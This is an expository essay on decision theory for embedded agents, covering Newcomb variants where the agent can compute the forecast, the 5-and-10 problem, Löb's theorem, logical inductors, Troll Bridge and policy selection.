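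*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two formal models. In both, the agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to one of them. The models use two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) for whole numbers and the stronger ZFC for sets. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that what PA proves about numbers is true.

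In the first model, the predictor searches through PA proofs of any length, while the agent searches through ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. The agent can't follow the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor forecasts one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. It then proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and one-boxes. In the second model, the agent has the unlimited PA search and the predictor has the limited ZFC search, so the agent can run the predictor's search to the end. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If the forecast is two-boxing, the best outcome it can prove is $1,000, from two-boxing. The agent therefore two-boxes in both cases. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor finds it and leaves box B empty.

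A comment on the post points out that the second agent doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps it is right to two-box. This is fair, because the two models differ in what the agent can trust as well as how much it can compute. But the comment still calls the result worrying. The agent proves that one-boxing would get it $0, and does not prove that one-boxing would get it $1,000,000.

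### Seeing the forecast

An agent can also learn the forecast by looking. MacDermott and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent will one-box upon seeing the money there. Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time. An agent that takes only box B when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both can expect $11,000, as in the original problem.

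CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, because once they have seen what is in box B, taking both gets them $1,000 more. If an EDT agent can't see into box B, it takes only that box and can expect $990,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. Similarly, an agent in Drescher's problem that always takes the better option would pay to have its computer slowed down, provided the predictor knew about the slowdown.

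A UDT agent doesn't need to avoid looking in box B. It doesn't update on what it sees there, so it chooses the policy worth $990,010 and leaves the extra $1,000 behind. Yet the same agent takes both boxes when it has calculated the forecast. This is hard to defend, because the agent knows the same thing in both cases and the forecast depends on its policy in both. The cases differ because UDT can represent the alternative observation, an empty box, and specify what the agent would do on seeing it, but can't represent the alternative result of a calculation.

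*When to take one box, when to take two* gives two-boxers a different reply, that "it's not a Newcomb problem if you know too much". Its predictor sorts people into categories, for example by gene variants, and forecasts one-boxing with a fixed probability for each category. Suppose two categories are equally common, and 90% of people in the first one-box, compared with 10% in the second. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first and two-boxing for everyone in the second, so it is right 90% of the time.

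For people who don't know their category, one-boxing is evidence of being in the first, so it has an expected value of $900,000, compared with $101,000 for two-boxing. But people who know they are in the first category also know that box B is full. They get $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,001,000 by two-boxing, and their choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains.

These people should surely take both boxes, since their genes would have produced the same forecast whatever they chose. Drescher's predictor instead makes its forecast by working out what the agent will do, including what the agent will do after computing the forecast. Once the agent knows the forecast, its choice gives it no further evidence about what was predicted, but the forecast still depends on the agent's program. A causal decision theorist will answer that only the choice's causal effects matter, as in the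 original dispute about Newcomb's problem.

### Who benefits from ignoring the forecast?

Demski's main example of an all-upside case in *Two Types of Updatelessness* is Agent Simulates Predictor. The case is all-upside because an agent that one-boxes regardless of what it computes leaves with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. In a mixed-upside case such as counterfactual mugging, only the agent's other possible selves benefit.

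The difference matters for designing decision theories, because some get the all-upside cases right but don't pay in the mugging. Demski's example is an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory. He thinks it unlikely that any natural theory would pay in the mugging but get the all-upside cases wrong. Policy selection, in which the agent fixes its policy after only a little thought, handles some cases of both types. But he suspects that an agent should have two separate mechanisms, because one for all-upside cases could come with firm guarantees, while mixed-upside cases call for compromise.

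One reader objected that the benefit goes to a different possible self in both cases. If an agent has just computed that the forecast is two-boxing, box B is empty, so the agent gets $0 by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing. The million goes to an agent that computes a forecast of one-boxing. According to the reader, the real difference is that the agent that is asked for $100 exists whatever it does, whereas the agent that has computed a forecast of two-boxing can make its own situation impossible by one-boxing.

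Demski agreed, and restated his distinction in terms of commitments. Any commitment rules out some possible worlds. In an all-upside case, the agent replaces them with worlds that are certainly better, while in a mixed-upside case it takes a gamble. This seems to answer the objection. If the agent's program one-boxes regardless and the predictor can prove this, no actual agent ever computes a forecast of two-boxing and gets nothing, so no actual agent loses anything, whereas in the mugging an actual agent hands over $100.

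One-boxing has no downside only if the predictor is never wrong. If it is right 99% of the time, then one time in a hundred an agent that is going to one-box will compute a forecast of two-boxing, and will leave with nothing when it could have had $1,000. That agent actually exists, and it gives up the $1,000 for the sake of the other ninety-nine. Still, one-boxing is the better policy whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and the agent can judge that from the predictor's record. In the logical mugging, by contrast, the odds may come only from the agent's earlier ignorance of a digit.

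### Is the problem fair?

No agent can do well in every problem, because a problem can punish agents for using a particular decision theory. If a predictor rewarded only agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, that would be no reason to choose alphabetically in general. Defenders of FDT say Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent chooses, not on how it reaches the choice.

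In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Leong doubts that this defence works for Drescher's problem. Suppose two agents one-box, the first by a simple rule and the second after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. They make the same choice, but the predictor above rewards only the first. Leong accepts that we may have to deal with unfair problems, but doesn't think a decision theory should have to do well on them.

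Dai replied that a problem is fair if it captures something about real problems, and that Drescher's problem captures something about bargaining. The game in which a human writes 9 and a UDT agent settles for 1 has the same structure. Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, but Dai could not find it in the work they cite and believes he came up with it himself. Leong answered that it is just part of life that predicting others well can put you at a disadvantage, since players sometimes have a reason to gang up on anyone too rational.

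Ordinary game theory supports Leong on this point. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. If the simulator is instead paid to simulate, it always does so, and the other player in effect moves first. The paper gives an example in which the simulator chooses the row, the other player chooses the column, and the simulator's payoff is listed first.

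| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses left, which is better for it in either row. The row player expects this and chooses down, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If the row player simulates the column player, the column player knows that the row player will respond to left with down and to right with up. It therefore chooses right and gets 2, while the row player gets 1, half of what it gets without simulation.

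But Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator always makes the best reply to what it learns, which they note limits how widely their results apply. An agent that was updateless about computed facts would not satisfy this assumption. If the row player would choose down even against right, and the column player knew this, the column player would go back to left. Their results explain why the ability to predict can be harmful, but they don't show that the harm is unavoidable.

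Leong also suspected that a theory which did well here would do badly elsewhere. Dai proposed a theory under which the agent first identifies the kind of problem it faces, then applies whichever decision theory suits it. This meets the objection in principle, but only if the predictor can follow the first step too. If the agent needs a long calculation to recognise a weak predictor, it is already too complicated for that predictor to follow.

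Slepnev listed three classes of problem he considers fair for UDT: games with a single player, programs that can use an oracle to check whether other programs halt, and formulas in the logic of provability. None of these classes consists of ordinary programs. He agreed that Drescher's problem doesn't seem fair in spirit and doesn't fit any of the classes, but left open whether a better class exists.

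Another reply is to consider a long series of these problems, each with far more computing power available than the last, so that the agent and the predictor both know what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor that learns from the agent's past choices. It eventually forecasts one-boxing for any agent that regularly one-boxes, however complicated the agent's program is. Then only the policy matters, as in Newcomb's problem. This is a good argument that the series is fair, but it doesn't make a single encounter with the proof-searching predictor any fairer.

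### When the predictor is too weak

Another doubt is whether such a weak predictor's forecast depends on the agent at all. Its entire program might be "return 2", with a note from the programmer claiming that it returns 2 only because the agent is going to two-box. The forecast would be correct for every agent that two-boxes, but no agent could change it by being different. The agent should take both boxes, since $1,000 is the most it can get.

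Drescher's predictor is not a constant, because it returns 1 if we replace the agent's program with one that plainly one-boxes. But some predictors fall between Drescher's and a constant. Suppose the predictor compares the agent's program with the single line "return 1" and predicts two-boxing if they differ at all. Its output depends on the agent's program, but any agent that thinks about its choice will find box B empty. Such an agent should also take both boxes, even though a simpler program would have got the million.

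So the forecast has to respond to the reasoning that this agent might use to arrive at one-boxing, and it is not enough that the forecast would have been different for some other agent. The sceptics are therefore right that an agent should not try to get a favourable forecast from every program called a predictor. But this gives no reason to two-box against a predictor that can follow a short argument for one-boxing, provided the agent stops when it has made that argument.

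### Deciding early

An agent may be unable to stop calculating before it learns the prediction. Suppose that it first calculates the probabilities of everything relevant, as far as its computing time allows, and only then compares its options. By that point it has simulated the predictor, and the comparison favours two-boxing. The predictor cannot follow the whole calculation, but it can prove that the agent will two-box. The agent would like the predictor to expect one-boxing, but its way of deciding prevents this.

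But an agent can choose at any point in its deliberation. A slow predictor may be able to follow the first few steps of a much faster agent's reasoning, and if the agent settles on one-boxing within those steps, the predictor can foresee that choice. The agent's later computations don't matter as long as it doesn't reconsider.

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, sketches a way to do this, using a predictor that forecasts one-boxing only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. The agent searches for proofs for a limited number of steps, with the rule that it two-boxes if it proves within those steps that the forecast is one-boxing. Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then forecast two-boxing, but the agent never has to act on the rule. If it found such a proof, it would two-box and the forecast would be wrong, which is impossible if both proof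 systems are sound. The rule therefore guarantees that the agent won't learn the forecast during those steps. The agent may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor forecasts one-boxing, which is what it needs to choose.

Dai pointed out that the agent could always prove the prediction by simulating the predictor, so a long enough proof search would find it. Nesov replied that the agent decides long before then, since the protected steps are very few compared with what it could compute. Dai then asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov had no complete answer, but suggested that an agent might treat all sorts of facts this way. He also listed an open problem, which was to prove that the agent and the predictor both arrive at one-boxing.

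The agent can also take too long to discover that it should decide early. Suppose a predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and forecasts two-boxing if the program hasn't finished. The agent looks for a reason to one-box by going through all possible proofs in order of length. If N is a large random number, writing it down takes about log₂ N binary digits. The predictor's program contains N, so any proof about that program must be at least as long. There are about N strings of that length, and the agent can't search through them before the N steps run out. If N has a much shorter description, such as a tower of powers of ten, the agent may find the proof in time.

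Practice could help an agent that doesn't have enough time for the search. It might first work on smaller problems of the same kind and notice that agents that settle on one-boxing early tend to find box B full. It could then settle on one-boxing early in the real problem, without proving anything about the predictor. But it has to learn this while the predictor can still follow what it is doing. If it learns this later, box B is empty and the best it can do is take the $1,000.

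## How can an agent consider an action it can prove it will not take?

An agent that can work out a predictor's forecast may also be able to work out its own choice. To choose, it must compare what would happen under each action, but it is a program and will take only one of them. Once it proves which one, it has also proved that it won't take the others, and the usual methods for working out their consequences fail.

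An EDT agent evaluates an action by conditioning on it. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(A and B) / P(A). If the agent is certain that it won't take A, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined. An agent that uses logical implication instead has a different problem. Once it has proved that it won't take A, it can prove that A would lead to any outcome, because anything follows from a false premise.

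Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which an agent gets 3 for choosing High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. A procedure has to find the best option for a program that always returns "Low". The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looks for an option that provably leads to each one, and recommends the first it finds. Since the program provably never returns "Medium", the procedure can prove that if the program returns "Medium", the agent gets 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

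### The 5-and-10 problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that the same defect can ruin a very easy choice. An agent that only wants money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

```
universe():
    if agent() = 10, return 10
    if agent() = 5, return 5

agent():
    for each proof up to some great length:
        if it proves "agent() = 5 implies universe() = x
                  and agent() = 10 implies universe() = y"
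        for some x greater than y, return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems, such as Peano arithmetic, that can express claims about what they can prove. If such a system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", it can also prove A. An essay in the science review Inference explains why this is surprising. If the system's axioms are sound, everything it can prove is true, so "if A is provable, then A is true" holds for every A. Yet the system can prove this only when it can also prove A. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

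Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof that the $5 is better, and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own system can follow these steps, so it can prove this.
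5. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no logical error. The agent refuses the $10 because it has proved that taking it leads to $0, and it can prove this only because it refuses the $10. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never finds out what it would have received.

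The example is contrived in that the agent needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. It could instead search for any proof of what the two actions lead to, shortest first, and act on the first one it finds. It would then take the $10, because the true answer has a very short proof. But in a more complicated universe, the true answer takes longer to prove, while the spurious proof barely gets longer because it depends mainly on the agent's own program. A reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* therefore expects that in a universe as complicated as ours, spurious proofs are more likely to come first.

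Making the agent slightly uncertain also doesn't help much. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. If it is unsure only whether its hardware will work, conditioning on the other action gives a defined result, but that result describes what happens when the hardware fails. An agent can therefore prefer $1 to $100 because it concludes that it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had disrupted its hardware.

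### Acting against the proof

One remedy, called the chicken rule, prevents the agent from proving what it will do. Before the agent compares its options, it looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Nesov's agent used a similar trick in Newcomb's problem by resolving to two-box if it proved too early that the forecast was one-boxing.

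In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the agent's system could prove that taking the $10 leads to $0. It can also prove, from the universe's program, that taking the $10 leads to $10. Together these prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, and since the system can also prove what the agent's program does, it would have proved a contradiction. So if the system is consistent, there is no such proof, and the agent never has to carry out the rule.

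Some agents have this protection without a separate rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that can search through all proofs and, like the procedure above, takes the first policy that provably leads to the best remaining outcome. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, and would choose it. This contradiction means that no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. The procedure failed on the program that always returns "Low" because that program doesn't act on the procedure's recommendation.

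These arguments apply only to agents that can prove what their actions lead to. Most agents have to rely on probabilities, and for them the natural version of the rule is to take any action whose probability falls below some small threshold. This rule will sometimes make the agent take such an action, whatever it is.

### Prices instead of proofs

A logical inductor can assign probabilities to statements that the agent can't yet prove, including statements about its own choices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines it in terms of a market. The inductor sets prices for statements every day while a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half.

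Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the day's prices. Some statements are still open, so a trader's holdings have a possible value for each way of settling them that fits the list of proved statements. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit over time while its possible losses stay limited. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and the market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover.

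Many good properties follow from this condition. The price of each statement eventually settles, because if it kept swinging, a trader could make unlimited money by buying low and selling high. Prices also come to reflect patterns before the theorem prover gets to the individual cases. If a program can't return both 0 and 1 on the same input, the prices of "it returns 0" and "it returns 1" should add up to at most $1 even before anybody has run the program, since a trader could otherwise profit by selling both. If nobody can find an efficient way to predict late digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees hold only in the long run, and that the bounds on how long that takes are poor.

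An agent could use these prices to estimate what it will receive, given that it takes each action. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant shows that this doesn't solve the 5-and-10 problem, even if the agent faces it every day. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets, which the market refunds if the condition is false. The trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and $0 if it takes the $10. Nobody else has enough money to correct the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The trader was right about the $5 and gets a refund on the $10, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

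As with the spurious proof, the agent never takes the action it is wrong about, so nothing corrects the mistake. Garrabrant's example shows only that some logical inductors make this mistake, and one reply describes it as a kind of worst case. According to another reply, an inductor that respected simple logic and gave probability 1 to everything already proved would get this problem right, because it is easy to prove that taking the $10 yields $10. But the purpose of using prices was to handle problems where the agent can't prove such things. A third reply suggested funding other traders to bet that the agent might take either bill, but that wouldn't hurt the rich trader, who loses money only if the agent takes the $10.

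### Exploring at random

The agent could therefore take each action now and then to see what happens. In Garrabrant's version, the agent occasionally explores, at times set by a pseudorandom number that the inductor can't predict. Whenever it explores by taking the $10, it gets $10, and the trader who bet it would get $0 loses money. The agent learns to take the $10 nearly always when it isn't exploring.

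An agent that explores every action will eventually try something disastrous. A deeper problem is that an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it to explore than when it chooses it deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. A theft caused by random exploration might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or regards it as a one-off. If the candidate steals as a matter of policy, the interviewer will see this and won't hire them.

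The same difference undermines cooperation. Suppose the agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier for the twins, against an about equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. At first both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. When the agent defects to explore, the opponent can't foresee it and still cooperates, so the agent gets $1,001,000. The agent learns that defecting pays $1,000 more and begins to defect regularly. The opponent learns to predict this and defects too, which leaves both with $1,000. If the agent now explores by cooperating, the opponent still defects and the agent gets nothing. Defecting looks $1,000 better at every stage, and the agent never learns that its regular choice determines what the opponent does.

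Garrabrant also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if the inductor's prices predict that it will take the $5. The agent can look up that prediction, which stays the same whichever bill it takes while exploring, so it learns to take the $10 and misses the larger reward. Exploration solves the 5-and-10 problem by making the action independent of the agent's usual reasons for it, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on the connection between the two.

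### Troll Bridge

An agent that explores or follows the chicken rule sometimes takes an action for some reason other than that it looks best. Sam Eisenstat devised a case that exploits this, which Demski presents in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the system the agent reasons in, is inconsistent. Since hardly anyone thinks arithmetic is inconsistent, the bridge looks safe.

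The agent searches for proofs of each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It can easily prove that staying yields 0.

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose it crosses anyway.
2. It would cross only if it had also proved that crossing leads to 0 or 10.
3. Crossing can't have two different payoffs, so arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross. But it does cross, and arithmetic can prove this from the agent's program. So arithmetic is inconsistent.
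4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
5. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. Since the agent can prove this conditional, by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to −10.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would make the bridge explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the choice itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its logic is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

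An agent that uses probabilities also refuses to cross, though it ought to be able to treat crossing as a small risk. Suppose it gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved, crosses if it gives crossing probability 0 (the chicken rule), and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected value. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose again that the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. Then crossing has a lower expected value than staying, so the agent would cross only because of the rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, so it stays. It would give up the payoff of 10 to avoid any loss from the explosion, even a millionth of a unit.

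Exploration doesn't help either if the troll also counts exploring as a bad reason to cross. According to Demski, an exploring agent that relies on a logical inductor may cross safely many times, getting 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops crossing. A simple learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs may also fail to cross, because the troll punishes it whenever it explores. But if it starts out confident that crossing is good, it crosses and becomes more confident, whereas no amount of initial confidence is enough for the agents that use logic.

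### Is the agent reasoning badly?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought that the first agent was perfectly sane. It would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, and that proof would also show that the agent's own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can prove. Demski largely accepted this for the agent that relies on proofs, but replied with a chess example. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She decides against it because she reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves. She should judge the move by what it leads to, and not assume that making it would turn her into a poor player.

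The reader replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day is right to be wary of moves that appeal to her on bad days. Demski accepted this point and no longer thought it a mistake to expect more blunders after a move that looks foolish. He still rejected a circular version of the argument, in which the move looks foolish only because blunders would follow, and blunders would follow only because the move is foolish. The agent that uses probabilities seems to reason in this circular way. It has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish, and it could have accepted the risk.

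Another comment distinguishes an observer's question from the agent's. Somebody who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because this agent crosses only if something has gone wrong. The agent is still deciding, so it should ask only what crossing would cause. The same distinction applies in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is evidence of a lesion but doesn't cause one. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because an inconsistency in the agent's logic would both make it cross and make the troll blow up the bridge.

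A third reader would think "I'm generally pretty reasonable", cross, and stop thinking about it. But the agent needs a way to know when to stop thinking. Demski pointed out that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable.

The case against the second agent seems strong, but the agent is hard to repair. The chicken rule keeps it from crossing the bridge, but removing the rule exposes it to spurious proofs, which are much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. Demski concludes that we must either find a different account of what would happen if an agent took an action it won't take, or accept that Troll Bridge is too hard.

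### What FDT would need

FDT offers such an account in principle. The agent supposes that its decision function returns "cross". If the consistency of arithmetic doesn't depend on the function, this supposition leaves it unchanged, and the agent crosses.

For physical causes, interventions are well understood. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes a model as a set of equations, one for each variable that the model explains. To set a variable, one deletes its equation and substitutes the chosen value into the other equations. Setting a person's choice to "smoke" leaves the lesion unchanged, because the equation for the lesion doesn't contain the choice. Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves every variable's value unchanged.

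Mathematics isn't divided into separate equations like this. If a program returns 5, one can't delete that fact and keep the rest of arithmetic, because the rest of arithmetic already implies it. FDT's graph is meant to specify which other logical facts would change if the output did, but nobody yet knows how to draw it. FDT's founders aren't sure that this can be done satisfactorily, but they regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. An FDT agent also needs only a small part of the graph, such as how a forecast depends on the agent's choice.

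Soares and Fallenstein show that even this part is hard to draw. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in a copy written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to handle an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and programs that never refer to the agent but whose outputs are correlated with its choice.

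Philosophers call suppositions of this kind counterpossibles, and formal work on them continues, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). On the traditional view, every conditional with an impossible premise is true, which doesn't help an agent choose between two bills.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the 5-and-10 problem looks easy to us because we describe it from outside. We can imagine putting a different agent in the same place, so we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world. The agent is inside the problem and can't make this separation. A person who knows she will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, and think she would have to be blind to do it, but she still sees that the $5 is worse. A formal agent can be just as certain that it will take the $5, and it then has absurd expectations about taking the $10.

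### Learning what would have happened

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes that an agent might not need to calculate the correct logical counterfactuals if it could learn useful ones. He compares this to probability theory, which requires beliefs to be consistent with each other but doesn't prescribe a particular prior. Similarly, an agent could hold many different beliefs about what its actions would lead to, as long as these beliefs obey a few rules. The basic rule is that if the agent believes an action would have some result, and then takes the action, the result must follow. The agent can therefore test its belief about any action by taking it.

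Such an agent can cross the bridge. Even if it had a proof that crossing leads to −10, its separate belief about what would happen if it crossed could still be favourable, so it might cross because crossing looked best. The troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason. The proof by Löb's theorem therefore fails, because it needs the agent to have crossed only for a bad reason. The agent then has no proof that crossing is bad, and nothing in its experience contradicts its favourable belief. One reader objected that the agent would have to be willing to ignore a proof about its own payoff. Demski accepts that crossing requires this, but adds that the agent would never face such a proof.

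The basic rule alone is too permissive, since it also allows an agent to two-box. Demski argues that if what an agent believes an action would bring about differs from what it expects given that it takes the action, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. He concludes that the two should agree in real situations, as EDT requires, but that the agent should learn from experience to make them agree rather than calculate one from the other.

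He does not yet know how to ensure this. He considers a repeated Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box, $10 at stake in the large one and a perfect predictor. Let p be the agent's probability that it one-boxes. On a causal hypothesis, one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10p. On a logical hypothesis, one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 1. Suppose the agent one-boxes and gets $10. The causal hypothesis implies that two-boxing would have paid $11. Nobody can check this, because the agent didn't two-box. Traders who bet that two-boxing would have paid $1 therefore probably never get their money back, and the agent may keep believing the causal hypothesis indefinitely.

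With conditional bets, these traders would get a refund, and the logical hypothesis would have an advantage because it is right about whichever action the agent takes. But proofs change the price of an ordinary conditional bet. Once the agent proves that crossing leads to −10, it expects −10 given that it crosses, and the Troll Bridge problem returns. Demski therefore wants a conditional bet whose price responds to experience but not to such proofs, and he has not constructed one. Even a complete solution would not solve counterfactual mugging, because the agent would still not be updateless.

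However well such a theory helps an agent understand what its actions would lead to, a predictor that responds to the agent's uncertainty can still make it expect to choose badly. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) contains a theorem about an observer, Emma, who is unsure which of n boxes Dan will choose. A predictor who knows her probabilities puts the prize in the first box to which she gives a probability of at most 1/n. Such a box must exist because her probabilities add up to 1. Emma must therefore give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to Dan choosing a wrong box, which is at least 90% with ten boxes. The same argument applies if Emma is the one choosing.

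Researchers have also recently tried to avoid relying on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent would keep its own way of deciding as it changes over time. Earlier researchers studied this question for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, but Löb's theorem posed serious obstacles. *Understanding Trust* instead sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

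*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes sense of a zero-probability action by having an agent that considers one infer that it is in a different universe from the actual one. The agent's beliefs include how other agents' policies might depend on its own, whereas game theorists usually assume that everyone else would act as before if one player acted differently. With suitable beliefs about this dependence, two agents can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. The approach removes the undefined probability, but what the agent expects from an untaken action now depends on which universes it considered possible and how likely it thought each was.

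## How could an agent set aside a logical fact it already knows?

Even an agent that knew exactly what each of its actions would lead to would refuse to pay in logical counterfactual mugging, because it has calculated that the digit is even and paying won't make it odd. Garrabrant treats this as a separate obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. To pay, an agent must choose its policy using beliefs that don't settle whether the digit is even or odd, and a logical inductor has no obvious way to recover such beliefs once it has calculated the digit.

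### A hidden bit

In Garrabrant's example, an agent again chooses between $5 and $10. The agent also knows a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that is hidden from the predictor. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus of $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. With an accurate predictor, the payoffs are as follows.

| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
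|---|---|---|---|
| always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The predictor is a much more powerful logical inductor that learns each bit long after the agent does. It can accurately predict what the agent would do given either value of the bit, and when the agent will explore. Exploration therefore doesn't mislead the agent here, although it did in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem.

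The agent still takes the $10 almost every time. If the bit is 1, its choice has no effect on what it would have done if the bit were 0. If the bit is 0, it cannot get the bonus. Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to taking the $5 if the bit is 0, so it is not reflectively consistent. Garrabrant compares this to keeping secrets. People who have no secret may still benefit from acting as if they might have one, even though this has some social drawbacks, because their silence then reveals nothing when they do have one.

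A Bayesian agent could solve the problem with UDT. It starts with a prior and changes its beliefs only by conditioning on what it learns, so it can go back to the prior and see that the third policy is worth $57.50. A logical inductor's prices come from trading instead of from conditioning a fixed prior. As new theorems arrive every day, money moves from traders who were wrong to traders who were right, and the next prices depend on who has money left. Nobody can work out from those prices what they would have been without a particular fact.

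### Why universal inductors don't help

Universal inductors were an attempt to supply the missing prior. A universal inductor runs the same kind of market as a logical inductor but is given no theorems, and its prices form a proper probability distribution every day. It behaves like a logical inductor for arithmetic when conditioned on the axioms of arithmetic. An agent could therefore try to use the unconditioned prices to choose a policy, which assigns an action to every set of theorems it might later see.

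This fails because a universal inductor is uncertain about which axioms hold, whereas the agent needs uncertainty about what a computation will return. A short program generates all the digits of pi. A sequence that matches pi for a billion places and then departs from it takes longer to describe, so a universal inductor assigns it a lower probability. Once the inductor has run for long enough and seen enough early digits, it predicts the distant ones correctly, even without being given any axioms. An agent that goes back to a state in which it knew no arithmetic can therefore still predict the digit.

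In the logical mugging, if the digit is odd, such an agent adopts the policy of paying, which earns it the reward, and it never has to pay. If the digit is even, it refuses. This is profitable if the predictor accepts it, but the agent is using its knowledge of the digit throughout.

Garrabrant explains the wider difficulty in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). The simple models in which UDT is well defined assume an agent that already knows all of logic and learns only by observing the world. It can write out a complete policy at the start, and its later selves can carry it out without thinking. An agent that learns logical facts becomes more capable over time, and its early self is too limited to list a response to everything it might later prove. The early self has to choose a program for its later self to run, and that program will reason in ways the early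 self can't follow. Garrabrant compares this to people trying to direct an AI more capable than they are.

### Choosing a policy early

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes a concrete version of this, called policy selection. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early probabilities to choose a program. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the program uses the later probabilities to choose an action. The agent never has to erase what it learns in the longer run, because it chose the program beforehand.

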